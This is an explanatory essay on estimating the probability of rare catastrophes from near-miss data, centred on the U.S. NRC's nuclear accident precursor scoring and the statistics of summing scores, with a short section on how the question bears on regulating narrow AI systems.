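# Estimating the Risk of Catastrophe from Near Misses in Automated Systems

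## What a near miss can say about a catastrophe that has not happened

A near miss is an event that caused little or no harm but could have caused serious harm if circumstances had been slightly different. For example, two airliners pass too close but land safely, or a reactor loses outside power and its backup generators start. Where disasters are rare but severe, industries have few to learn from, so their engineers and regulators collect near misses. Some use these records to find and fix hazards. Others also use them to estimate how often a disaster will occur, even one that has never happened, but this second use is disputed.

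A kitchen accident illustrates the main terms. A cook puts a pan of oil on to heat, goes to answer the phone and forgets it. The forgotten pan is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts a possible accident. A barrier is anything that can stop an accident once it has started, such as a thermostat that cuts the heat, a smoke alarm, or a person with a lid to smother the flames. If the alarm brings the cook back in time, the household has had a near miss. A precursor is an observed event or fault that forms part of a known or plausible path to a catastrophe. The forgotten pan is a precursor, and so is a dead alarm battery found while the cooker is cold, although the dead battery is not a near miss. Exposure is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred, here the number of meals cooked. Three forgotten pans a year is a much higher rate per meal for a student who cooks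 only on Sundays than for a restaurant. Tail risk is the probability of losses far larger than those usually observed, here the small probability that a forgotten pan destroys the house rather than just the pan.

Industries define "precursor" differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), which came out of a workshop of aerospace, aviation, chemical, health-care and nuclear specialists, counts all the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines a precursor more narrowly, as an initiating event that could lead to accident conditions. That definition would exclude the dead battery. If the threshold is high, analysts miss dangerous events that nobody anticipated, and if it is low, they get too many false alarms. The National Academy of Engineering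 adds that it may be impossible to define precisely what to report for a new or immature technology.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The obvious evidence that a system is safe is that nothing terrible has happened yet. If a catastrophe has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability is 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n$, or about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents this rule to surgeons who were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications, and gives it as valid for $n$ above 30.

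If each year of running one system counts as a trial, a thousand system-years without a catastrophe are still consistent with a probability as high as 0.3% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 systems would average three catastrophes a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million per year takes three million system-years without a catastrophe. These trials are hard to accumulate because they have to be independent. A thousand copies of one program running through the same uneventful year amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials, and a major software update may restart the count.

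*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors gave a new one to 167 patients and saw no reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one, so on this record alone the new agent could be much worse.

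A tighter estimate requires other information. Winkler and colleagues add it through Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states a belief in advance (the prior) and then updates it with the data. Their prior is centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that level. After the 167 clean cases, their estimate is 0.022%, with a 95% upper point of 0.11%. This result depends heavily on the prior, which is reasonable because there is an old agent to base it on. A new kind of system may have nothing comparable, and the result can then vary widely with the choice of prior. After ten clean trials, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral put the 95% upper point anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

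The bound is also not an estimate, though people are tempted to use it as a cautious one, which can understate the danger. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is set at the bound, 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With the authors' best estimate of that rate, the chance is 5.3%, almost three times as high.

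### The rate formula

Near misses are a source of the other information that a clean record lacks. The idea is to break the catastrophe into steps, some of which happen often enough to count:

catastrophe rate = sum over initiating events of (rate of the event × probability that every barrier then fails)

The yearly rate of catastrophe is $\lambda_C = \sum_i \lambda_i\,p_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the yearly rate of initiating event $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that all the barriers fail once that event occurs.

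Chemical engineers do this calculation routinely. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a fuel tank like the one at Buncefield in England, where an overfilled petrol tank led to an enormous explosion in December 2005. Operators can overfill a tank by opening the valves to the wrong one, which may already be full. Chambers supposes that they make this mistake once in 200 transfers and that the site makes 50 transfers a year. That gives 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 overfills a year, or one every four years, if nothing intervenes. A high-level alarm that fails one time in ten, the lowest failure rate Chambers will assume for it, reduces the figure to 0.025. If there is also an automatic shut-off, independent of the alarm, that fails one time in a hundred, the rate falls to 0.00025 a year, or once in 4,000 years.

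That is the contribution of one mistake. Chambers lists four more initiating events, including a stuck level gauge and a miscalculation of the free space in the tank, and adds up all five contributions. Some analysts consider only the worst initiating event and so underestimate how much protection the tank needs. If all five contributed equally, these analysts would count only a fifth of the total.

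The stuck gauge also shows why $p_i$ must be calculated separately for each initiating event. The high-level alarm reads from the same gauge, so when the gauge sticks, the alarm fails too and the one-in-ten figure no longer applies. This is a common-cause failure, in which several barriers or systems fail for one shared reason. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would not account for it.

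Near misses help estimate both factors. A hundred tanks of this kind would produce about 25 wrong line-ups a year, and in two or three of them the alarm would fail too. Those counts give the first factor directly and a good part of the second. Without near-miss data, the operators would need 12,000 tank-years with no overfill to reach the same once-in-4,000-years figure as an upper bound. But fewer events get past each barrier. The alarm and the shut-off would both fail during a wrong line-up only about once in 40 years across all hundred tanks, and the tank would then overflow. The operators therefore have to estimate the last barrier's reliability from bench tests or a model, and assume that it does not fail for the same reason as the others.

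Near misses in which barriers fail together can test the assumption that barriers fail independently. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if two failures tend to occur together, precursors involving both will turn up more often than predicted by a model that treats them as independent. An analyst who finds more double failures in the log than the model predicts knows that the calculated risk is too low.

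Even the first factor must be estimated with care, because some events are never reported. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a database of anonymous reports from Australian anaesthetists. Of the first 1,000 reports, 80 concerned a disconnected breathing circuit. The risk analysts assumed that anaesthetists reported one such event in ten, so they took the 80 reports to represent 800 events and estimated a rate of 7.2 per 10,000 operations. If the anaesthetists had reported only one in twenty, the true rate would have been double.

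Paté-Cornell also describes a case in which analysts calculated "the probability of an accident that has not happened yet". Because of rare maintenance errors on one type of airliner, movable surfaces on the front edge of the wing sometimes dropped on one side during flight. No accident had followed, apparently because the drop had never come at a critical time. The analysts estimated how likely it was to happen at take-off, at landing or in bad weather. The airline changed its maintenance procedure in response, so nobody can now check the estimate against events. The second factor in the formula therefore has to include lucky timing as well as the barriers that engineers design.

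In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student estimated the risk of losing a space shuttle through failure of its heat-shield tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. They used as a precursor the poorly bonded tiles that technicians had found during maintenance. NASA thought this estimate too high and had a contractor redo the analysis, this time counting tiles lost in flight. One tile had been lost in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. The later loss of two more tiles brought it back to about 1 in 1,000. The choice of precursor had changed the estimate by a factor of three, and the rarer precursor gave the less stable estimate.

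In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry after debris struck its left wing at launch. The 1990 study had warned about debris from the insulation of the external fuel tank. But the formula adds up only the paths that someone has listed, and the study had generally not examined the reinforced carbon on the edge of the wing, which the debris seems to have hit first.

### Why the question arises for narrow AI

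A narrow system is an automated system built for one task or domain, however capable or autonomous it is. Autopilots, driverless cars and trading programs are examples. Some proposals for governing AI would restrict general systems severely and narrow ones lightly, so how much we can learn about the risk of catastrophe from the past failures of narrow systems has become a policy question.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks come from systems in the "triple-intersection" of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Under his proposal, developers of these systems would be strictly liable for harm, meaning nobody would have to prove fault, and would need a national authority to approve their safety plans before training. Developers of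 weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbor" and face ordinary fault-based liability instead. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under the considerable regulation it already has, without the enhanced liability.

Aguirre does not claim that systems outside the intersection are safe. He writes only that a tool is not inherently unsafe, and he contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Under his tiered scheme, a system strong in one of the three properties might need a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptable, depending on its use. A system strong in two would need independent audits and a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm. He lists autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots as strong in autonomy, and by his definitions one that also matched human experts at its task would be strong in two properties. He would put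 an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

So some narrow systems would need a figure for the risk of major harm. Aguirre says a guarantee should include "a number characterizing the probability of something happening" and a reason to believe the number. For a system that has never had a catastrophe, the number cannot come from counting catastrophes, and the $3/n$ bound is usually far too loose to be reassuring. Judging whether narrow systems are safe enough for lighter rules therefore depends partly on evidence from their smaller failures.

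### Four positions on the evidence

Nuclear regulators treat a near miss as something close to a measurement. They use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident probabilities from models of how components, barriers and people fail, to work out how likely each event was to end in damage to the reactor core.

Statisticians who study extreme losses can fit a curve to the sizes of past losses and extend it beyond the largest one on record, without modeling the system that produced the losses.

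Aviation analysts use incident reports mainly to find hazards. They are wary of counting the reports because pilots and controllers file them voluntarily, so a change in the number of reports is not a reliable sign of a change in safety (Tamuz 2004, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*).

Sceptics doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of large failures from small ones. The two may have different causes, in which case an operator could eliminate most of the small failures without changing the chance of a catastrophe.

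## How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Since 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored near misses at working nuclear power plants through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. Each score is the probability that an event would have led to core damage, which happens when cooling fails and the reactor's fuel overheats. Because all the scores refer to the same outcome, analysts can rank a transformer fire against a broken valve that nobody noticed for months. Core damage alone would not cause a public disaster, because the containment building would also have to fail before large amounts of radioactive material escaped.

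### From Three Mile Island to the first scores

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first PRA of commercial nuclear power. In 1978 a review panel, the Lewis Committee, recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data and apply the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred. The NRC started a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage that March. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, writes that the accident set the programme's direction, because people wanted to know how likely another Three Mile Island was, whether existing risk assessments could have predicted it, and how close other reactors had already come.

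The first report, published in June 1982, identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. It scored them with event trees, which are diagrams that start from an initiating event and branch at each barrier, with a probability on every branch. The report used two standard sets of trees, one for each type of reactor in the American fleet. Each set covered four initiating events: a loss of the main water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, a loss of outside power, a small coolant leak, and a break in a steam line.

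*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), the programme's second report on reactor events, records the industry's complaint that the standard trees overlooked features of individual plants that would have made some events less serious. The complaint was reasonable, and over the next decade the analysts made their models more specific. They first sorted the plants into classes, and for the events of 1994 they used 75 plant-specific models to cover more than 100 reactors. But Sattison points out that if a model is too specific to one plant, there is too little operating data to evaluate events with confidence.

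### Choosing which events to score

Federal law requires operators to send the NRC a licensee event report when a plant deviates from the terms of its licence, or when a safety function fails or degrades. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory check each report against criteria in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). They keep a report if, for example, the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else also went wrong, if the plant lost outside power, or if a safety system could not have done its job. They can also keep other reports on their own judgement. They screen out about 85% of reports.

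An analyst then looks at the rest. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event was not a precursor. If inspectors have already scored a fault, the analyst can use their result, provided it accounted for everything else that was out of order at the time. The analyst studies the remaining events in detail, changing each plant's risk model to match what happened there.

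### Scoring an initiating event

To score an event such as a loss of outside power, the analyst sets its probability in the model to 1, because it happened, and marks any equipment that broke down or was out of service as failed. All other barriers keep their usual chance of failing, including those that worked during the event. If the analyst treated the barriers that worked as certain to work, every near miss would score zero.

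The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. Cottrell and colleagues describe it as a measure of the protection that remained.

An invented plant shows the arithmetic. Outside power fails and the reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat, so the plant has to keep cooling it. Two emergency diesel generators start automatically, and either can run the cooling pumps. If neither works, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity can take over. If that fails too, the crew has to get outside power back before the fuel overheats. Suppose that both diesels fail with probability 0.002, the steam-driven pump with probability 0.05, and the crew fails to restore power in time with probability 0.1. Then

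CCDP = 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or $10^{-5}$.

Now suppose that one diesel was already out for maintenance when the power failed. Only one diesel has to fail, and a single diesel fails with probability 0.03. The score becomes 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015, or $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is fifteen times higher. The event tree has four possible endings:

| What happens after outside power fails | Both diesels available | One diesel already out |
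|---|---|---|
| A diesel supplies power | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| No diesel works, but the steam-driven pump does | 0.0019 | 0.0285 |
| Diesels and pump fail, but outside power returns in time | 0.00009 | 0.00135 |
| Core damage | 0.00001 | 0.00015 |

In both cases the reactor could have come through unharmed, and a plain log might list both as "loss of outside power, no damage".

The 0.002 chance that both diesels fail includes common-cause failures, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both. If the diesels failed independently, it would be 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, less than half as large. The score therefore depends on why the first diesel was out. If it broke down instead of being in planned maintenance, the second may have the same fault, so its chance of failing rises from 0.03 to 0.002/0.03, or about 0.07, and the score rises to about $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$.

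Real branch probabilities come largely from the combined experience of many plants. Sattison explains that the early analysts divided the number of failures in the operating record by an estimate of how many times plants had needed the equipment to work, both in tests and in real events. Cottrell and colleagues used data from 1969 to 1981 to estimate that emergency power failed with probability 0.0022 at one type of reactor and 0.00037 at the other. They warned that individual plants could differ substantially from these averages.

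An event similar to the invented case happened at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina in February 1996. Transformer faults cut off outside power while an emergency diesel generator was out for maintenance. The NRC scored the event at $2 \times 10^{-3}$, or 1 in 500.

### Scoring a fault when nothing else went wrong

Often there is no initiating event. A mechanic tests a diesel, finds that it will not run, and works out that it would not have run at any time in the past three months. Outside power stayed on throughout, so nobody needed the diesel. For a degraded condition like this, the NRC calculates the increase in core damage probability over the period of the fault, written ΔCDP:

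ΔCDP = (raised rate − normal rate) × duration

Suppose a plant's core damage rate is normally $1 \times 10^{-5}$ a year and a failed diesel generator raises it to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. If the fault lasts 96 days, it increases the probability of core damage by $4 \times 10^{-5} \times 96/365$, or about $1 \times 10^{-5}$. The increase would reach $1 \times 10^{-6}$, the NRC's threshold for a precursor, after about nine days.

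The rates here are invented, but the 96 days come from a real case. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a diesel generator serving both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania was inoperable for 96 days because an electrical part failed. Inspectors rated the fault "White", which means an increase of between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. To cause an increase of that size over 96 days, the fault must have raised each reactor's core damage rate by between $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$ a year.

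Regulators calculate the raised rate by adding up the same event trees with the rate formula. While a fault lasts, it raises the probability that the barriers fail, so the score depends heavily on timing. Suppose the invented plant loses outside power once in 50 years and takes one diesel out for five days. If the power stays on, the ΔCDP accounts for how unlikely a power loss was during those days, and the loss-of-power tree adds only 0.02 × 0.00014 × 5/365, or about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. If the power fails during those days, the CCDP takes the loss as given, and the event scores $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, almost four thousand times as much.

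Two faults at once can be much worse than the same faults at different times, so analysts search a plant's other reports for overlaps. In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel fails its monthly test, so it may have been useless for the whole month, and the other diesel was out for maintenance for five days of that month. Suppose that losing one diesel raises the core damage rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, as before, and losing both raises it to $10^{-3}$. The 25 days with one diesel missing add about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to the probability of core damage. The five days with neither add about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly five times as much.

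This search has gaps. Analysts look back no more than a year, and they do not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap. They do check for the overlap if the later report itself becomes a potential precursor. Operators usually do not have to report the failure of one of several parallel sets of safety equipment, though inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional risk analysts partly make up for this.

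### What the scores can reveal

The best argument for scoring is that an event's danger often has little to do with how alarming it looked. In April 1991 the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina reported that relief valves and a drain line in its emergency cooling system had failed. If the plant had needed emergency cooling, much of the water would have gone to the wrong place. The fault had existed for the whole period between two refuelling shutdowns. The NRC scored it at $6 \times 10^{-3}$, three times its score for the loss of power at Catawba.

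Scoring also lets analysts combine faults that a log would list separately. In 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. On other dates, it emerged that debris might have clogged the sump that supplies water for emergency cooling, and that the high-pressure pumps might have performed poorly. The NRC analyzed all of these problems together and also got $6 \times 10^{-3}$. This is the most recent event on its July 2024 list of "significant" precursors, which score at least 1 in 1,000 and are included in the NRC's reports to Congress.

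The programme also scores events regardless of blame, unlike the NRC's inspection process, which evaluates a fault only if the operator did something wrong. When a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, inspectors at first expected to issue a finding, but the NRC later decided that no shortcoming by the operator had caused the failure, so there was no inspection score. Precursor analysts still scored the failure, calculating $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for one of the plant's two reactors and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the other.

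### The threshold and a fire that did not count

A degraded condition is a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least $10^{-6}$. For initiating events, the threshold can be higher and varies between plants. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage if the plant permanently lost its normal means of removing heat but all its safety equipment worked. If that probability is above $10^{-6}$, it becomes the plant's threshold. This rule excludes ordinary shutdowns in which no safety equipment fails.

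It also excluded an event at Waterford in Louisiana that looked serious. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, so one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment lost outside power and had to run on its diesel generator. The plant's fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Meanwhile, the valves that control the water supply to the steam generators had switched to manual control. Too much water flowed in, which cooled the reactor coolant and lowered its pressure enough to trigger a signal for emergency cooling. The pressure recovered before the emergency pumps injected any water.

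Analysts modelled the Waterford fire as a shutdown with the second transformer lost and got a CCDP of $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Waterford's threshold is $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, three times as high, so the NRC did not count the fire as a precursor. Four months later South Texas 1 lost outside power, and the NRC counted that event even though its score was only $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The yearly number of precursors therefore doesn't show how many events exceeded one fixed level of danger, and the scores are a better basis for comparing plants.

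### The results for 2024

The NRC reviewed 165 event reports issued in 2024. It screened out 141 and analysed the other 24. Eight of those described nine precursors, because the Susquehanna report covered two reactors. A tenth came from an inspection at Waterford, where a diesel generator had failed during a 24-hour test in October and the operator had issued no event report.

Only two of the ten were initiating events, both at South Texas. Six involved emergency diesels or their support equipment, and these faults lasted between 93 and 274 days. The diesels are idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until somebody tests them.

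Most of these scores are ranges rather than single numbers. Eight of the ten precursors came from inspection findings, for which the NRC uses the inspectors' colour as the official result. Seven were White, a band whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit. The eighth, the Waterford diesel, had only a preliminary rating until June 2025, when the NRC made it White too. Only the other two precursors, both at South Texas 1, had their own numbers: $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for the loss of power and a preliminary $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for a faulty relief valve.

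Ten is a fairly ordinary number for recent years. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists six precursors for 2018. There were 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 scored $10^{-4}$ or more, and they account for most of the decade's total risk. The NRC found no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors during the decade, but noted that diesel failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the highest three-year figure in the programme's history.

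Earlier counts were higher, but they are hard to compare. Cottrell and colleagues found 58 precursors among about 8,400 reports from 1980 and 1981, when there was no numerical threshold. Analysts counted 48 precursors in 1984, 63 in 1985 and 34 in 1986, including some that scored below one in a billion. With a cut-off at $10^{-6}$, those three counts would have been 33, 40 and 19. The NRC began to separate out the low scores with the events of 1987, when 33 of 63 precursors were above the line. Sattison gives the counts for the next ten years, along with the number of potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to score, in some years for lack of information:

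| Year | Precursors | Potentially significant but not scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 |
| 1993 | 16 | 19 |
| 1994 | 9 | 12 |
| 1995 | 10 | 1 |
| 1996 | 14 | 2 |
| 1997 | 5 | 0 |

The first column may reflect a large improvement in safety, but two changes in the NRC's method could each have lowered scores even if plants had become no safer. In the analyses for 1992 and 1993, the NRC began giving plants credit for backup equipment that the basic models had left out, and in those for 1994 it switched to the plant-specific models. Sattison concludes that the reports should not be used to work out overall trends in risk, because the selection rules and the models changed too much.

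The second column is more worrying, because in 1990 analysts set aside almost twice as many potentially significant events as they scored. The events they set aside may have been the most informative, since, as Sattison points out, a noteworthy event that analysts cannot fit into the risk models is a sign that the models may be inadequate.

### What made the scores possible

The programme had an unusually complete record to work from. Event reports follow a standard format, and the NRC questions the operator about anything unclear. It also stations inspectors permanently at every plant, so an operator who hides an event is likely to be caught, and the penalties are severe. Sattison writes that "compliance is virtually absolute". The NRC's basic inspection programme still takes thousands of hours for each of the 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025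 reactor report*. Inspections matter because event reports can miss precursors such as the Waterford diesel, which the NRC learned of from an inspection.

Even in nuclear power, the number of event reports depends on the reporting rules as well as on how plants perform. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) put the number of reports reviewed at 300 to 400 a year, and the 2024 edition put it at 100 to 200. NRC staff have also been preparing a rule to drop some non-emergency event reports. They argue that these reports are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate other records, and that dropping them would save money. If similar cuts reached the licensee event reports, it would be harder to tell whether a fall in precursors came from safer plants or from less reporting.

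America's hundred or so plants also use only two basic types of reactor, so analysts could pool the failures of diesels, pumps and valves over thousands of tests. A single plant would have to run for a very long time before analysts could tell from its records alone that both its diesels fail together twice in a thousand attempts.

Finally, the risk models existed before the programme did. The Reactor Safety Study had already listed the main paths to core damage, so analysts could place an event on an existing path instead of inventing one afterwards to fit it. The models have since expanded to cover more hazards. The NRC has included earthquakes in the scores of all degraded conditions since 2018, and high winds since 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to use other studies to judge whether these could raise a fault's score above the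 threshold.

The review process catches some errors. A second analyst and a branch chief check every evaluation, and the operator has 30 days to comment on any event the NRC intends to call a precursor. Operators know their equipment best but also have a reason to argue for a lower score. Their comments can correct a wrong assumption about a pump or a procedure, but are less likely to identify a path to core damage that nobody has modeled.

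## Adding scored near misses into a catastrophe rate

Each score is a fraction of an accident, so analysts can add scores. A hundred events that each had a 1% chance of ending in core damage add up to one expected core-damage accident. If those events occurred over 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the estimated rate is one accident per 1,000 reactor-years.

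### The sum estimator

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda_C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j s_j$$

where $T$ is the exposure in reactor-years and $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th precursor on record. It follows from the rate formula $\lambda_C = \sum_i \lambda_i p_i$. Nobody knows the true rate $\lambda_i$ of an initiating event, but if it happened $n_i$ times in $T$ reactor-years, the natural estimate is $n_i/T$. Putting that into the formula gives $\sum_i n_i p_i / T$, which is the same as adding $p_i$ once for every event that occurred.

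Suppose 100 plants like the invented one run for ten years and lose outside power 20 times. In 19 of these events both diesels are available, and each event scores $10^{-5}$. In the other event one diesel is out for maintenance, and the score is $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$. The scores add up to $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives a rate of $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per reactor-year. The event with a diesel out for maintenance accounts for 44% of that rate.

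For this estimate, Cottrell and colleagues added only the scores of events that had disturbed the plant. They left out faults that mechanics found while nothing else was wrong, such as a diesel generator that failed a test. Including these would count the same danger twice, because the sum already includes the times when the power failed while a diesel generator was out. Operators usually did not have to report losses of the main water supply, or feedwater, although some plants had more than one a year. The analysts therefore estimated the contribution of these losses from a typical event tree and added it to the sum.

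The estimate assumes that operators report every important event, since an unreported event counts as zero. It also assumes that the plants are similar enough to pool, and the result describes an average plant rather than any real one. Finally, it assumes that the rate stays roughly constant over the period, although engineers keep changing plants in response to the events in the record.

The barriers must also be as reliable in an emergency as they are on average. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that they are often less reliable, so multiplying the rate of initiating events by the average chance of barrier failure gives too low a figure. Their example is Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami washed away 12 of 13 emergency diesel generators. Summed scores partly avoid this problem because they reflect what failed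 in each event, but the failure chances they use for the barriers that worked still come largely from routine tests. Wortman and colleagues also conclude that the multiplication can never give too high a figure, which seems too strong. An operator who postpones diesel maintenance because of a hurricane forecast makes the barriers more reliable than average just when the power is likely to fail.

### Why the sum tends to be too high

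Cottrell and colleagues recognised that their method could count failures twice. Suppose a plant has one barrier, which fails in two of 100 initiating events, causing two accidents. The analysts score each accident as 1. From the same record, they estimate the barrier's failure probability as 2/100, and they score each of the 98 events in which it worked as 0.02. The total is 2 + 98 × 0.02 = 3.96 accidents, although only two happened, because each failure is counted once as an event and again through the failure probability.

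More barriers can make this worse. Suppose there are three, each needed only if the one before it fails, and they fail independently with small probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. The true chance that an initiating event becomes an accident is $abc$. The scores add up as follows:

| What happened | Share of events | Score | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier worked | about 1 | $abc$ | $abc$ |
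| First failed, second worked | about $a$ | $bc$ | $abc$ |
| First two failed, third worked | about $ab$ | $c$ | $abc$ |
| All three failed | $abc$ | 1 | $abc$ |

Any single row would give a fair estimate of the accident rate, but adding all four gives a rate four times too high. The NRC's current threshold reduces this overestimate by excluding ordinary shutdowns.

The last row contains the accidents themselves. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because core damage occurred. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, a 2018 study from ETH Zürich, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues object that this also over-counts. If the relief valve that stuck open had closed, the same loss of feedwater might have been only a near miss. They want a consistent rule for where the observed part of a precursor ends, with a probability below 1 for everything after that point. Leaving the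 accident out would also be wrong, because it is the strongest evidence in the record that the barriers can fail.

The double counting is less serious when failures share a common cause, because the average failure probability then understates the chance that the next barrier will fail. Cottrell and colleagues thought that most real cases lay between full dependence and pure coincidence. They also listed errors that would make the estimate too low, including unreported events and accidents for which no precursor had been seen, such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe.

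### Alternatives to the sum

An analyst can avoid double counting by using the first row's method for every event. The analyst counts the initiating events, estimates each barrier's failure probability once from the whole record, and multiplies them together. This uses each failure only once, but it ignores which failures happened together, and learning that is one of the main reasons for studying precursors.

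Statisticians have proposed several other estimators, including one by Cooke and Goossens, one by Bier and one by Abramson. A Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared these three with the plain sum on the NRC's precursors from 1990 to 1993 to determine how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice. Such a comparison measures how far the estimators disagree, but it cannot identify the most accurate one because nobody knows the true rate of core damage. The argument that the sum is biased therefore remains theoretical.

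Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several estimators by simulation. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true accident rate, generates artificial records from it, and can see how far each estimator's result is from that rate. The weakness is that the simulated plant fails only in the ways the analyst has programmed.

Later work has moved towards Bayesian methods. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) applies one to oil spills, using the Deepwater Horizon accident as its case. The method also estimates the prior from related data. It responded more strongly to changes in the precursor data than a conventional Bayesian calculation did, which is an advantage only if those data are reliable.

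### The estimates for 1969 to 1981

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) used the 169 precursors in the programme's first report to estimate a rate of $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$ to $4.5 \times 10^{-3}$ core-damage accidents per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core-damage accident every two to six years on average.

*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) describes a review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Some of the review's criticisms were reasonable, for instance that the analysts had given operators too little credit for improvising. But the reviewers counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those extra years, which lowers the rate. They also assumed that the repairs made after the worst events had worked, which is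 fair when estimating the risk after 1979 but not the risk in the 1970s.

The NRC's contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ and $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$, and Cottrell and colleagues later gave a single revised figure of $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$. The average from individual plants' published risk assessments was about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly an eighth of that figure. Minogue considered the core damage rate the programme's least reliable result, because it lies at the far end of the event tree, where most of the number comes from extrapolation.

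Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the original estimate, according to Cottrell's preface to the 1982 report. Figures from Wheatley and colleagues give almost the same share. They count about 860 American reactor-years before 1980, and the scores from that period, excluding Three Mile Island, add up to about 0.87. Counting the accident as 1 brings the total to 1.87, of which the accident is 53%, and gives a rate of $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ per reactor-year. This checks the arithmetic but is not independent evidence, because the ETH Zürich group used the NRC's scores for American events.

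The rest of the original estimate came largely from two other events. In 1975 a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama disabled much of the plant's equipment, and in 1978 Rancho Seco in California lost many of its instruments. The estimate was extremely uncertain because so much of it depended on three events. Cottrell asked if anyone in early 1979 could have said whether to expect an accident like Three Mile Island every four years or every hundred. A simple calculation suggested that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

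The figure was also out of date when it appeared. In *Board Notification*, a memo to the boards that licensed new reactors, Purple (1982) explained that the estimate was the contractors' and not an NRC position. He expected changes the NRC had already required to address about 85% of the estimated risk.

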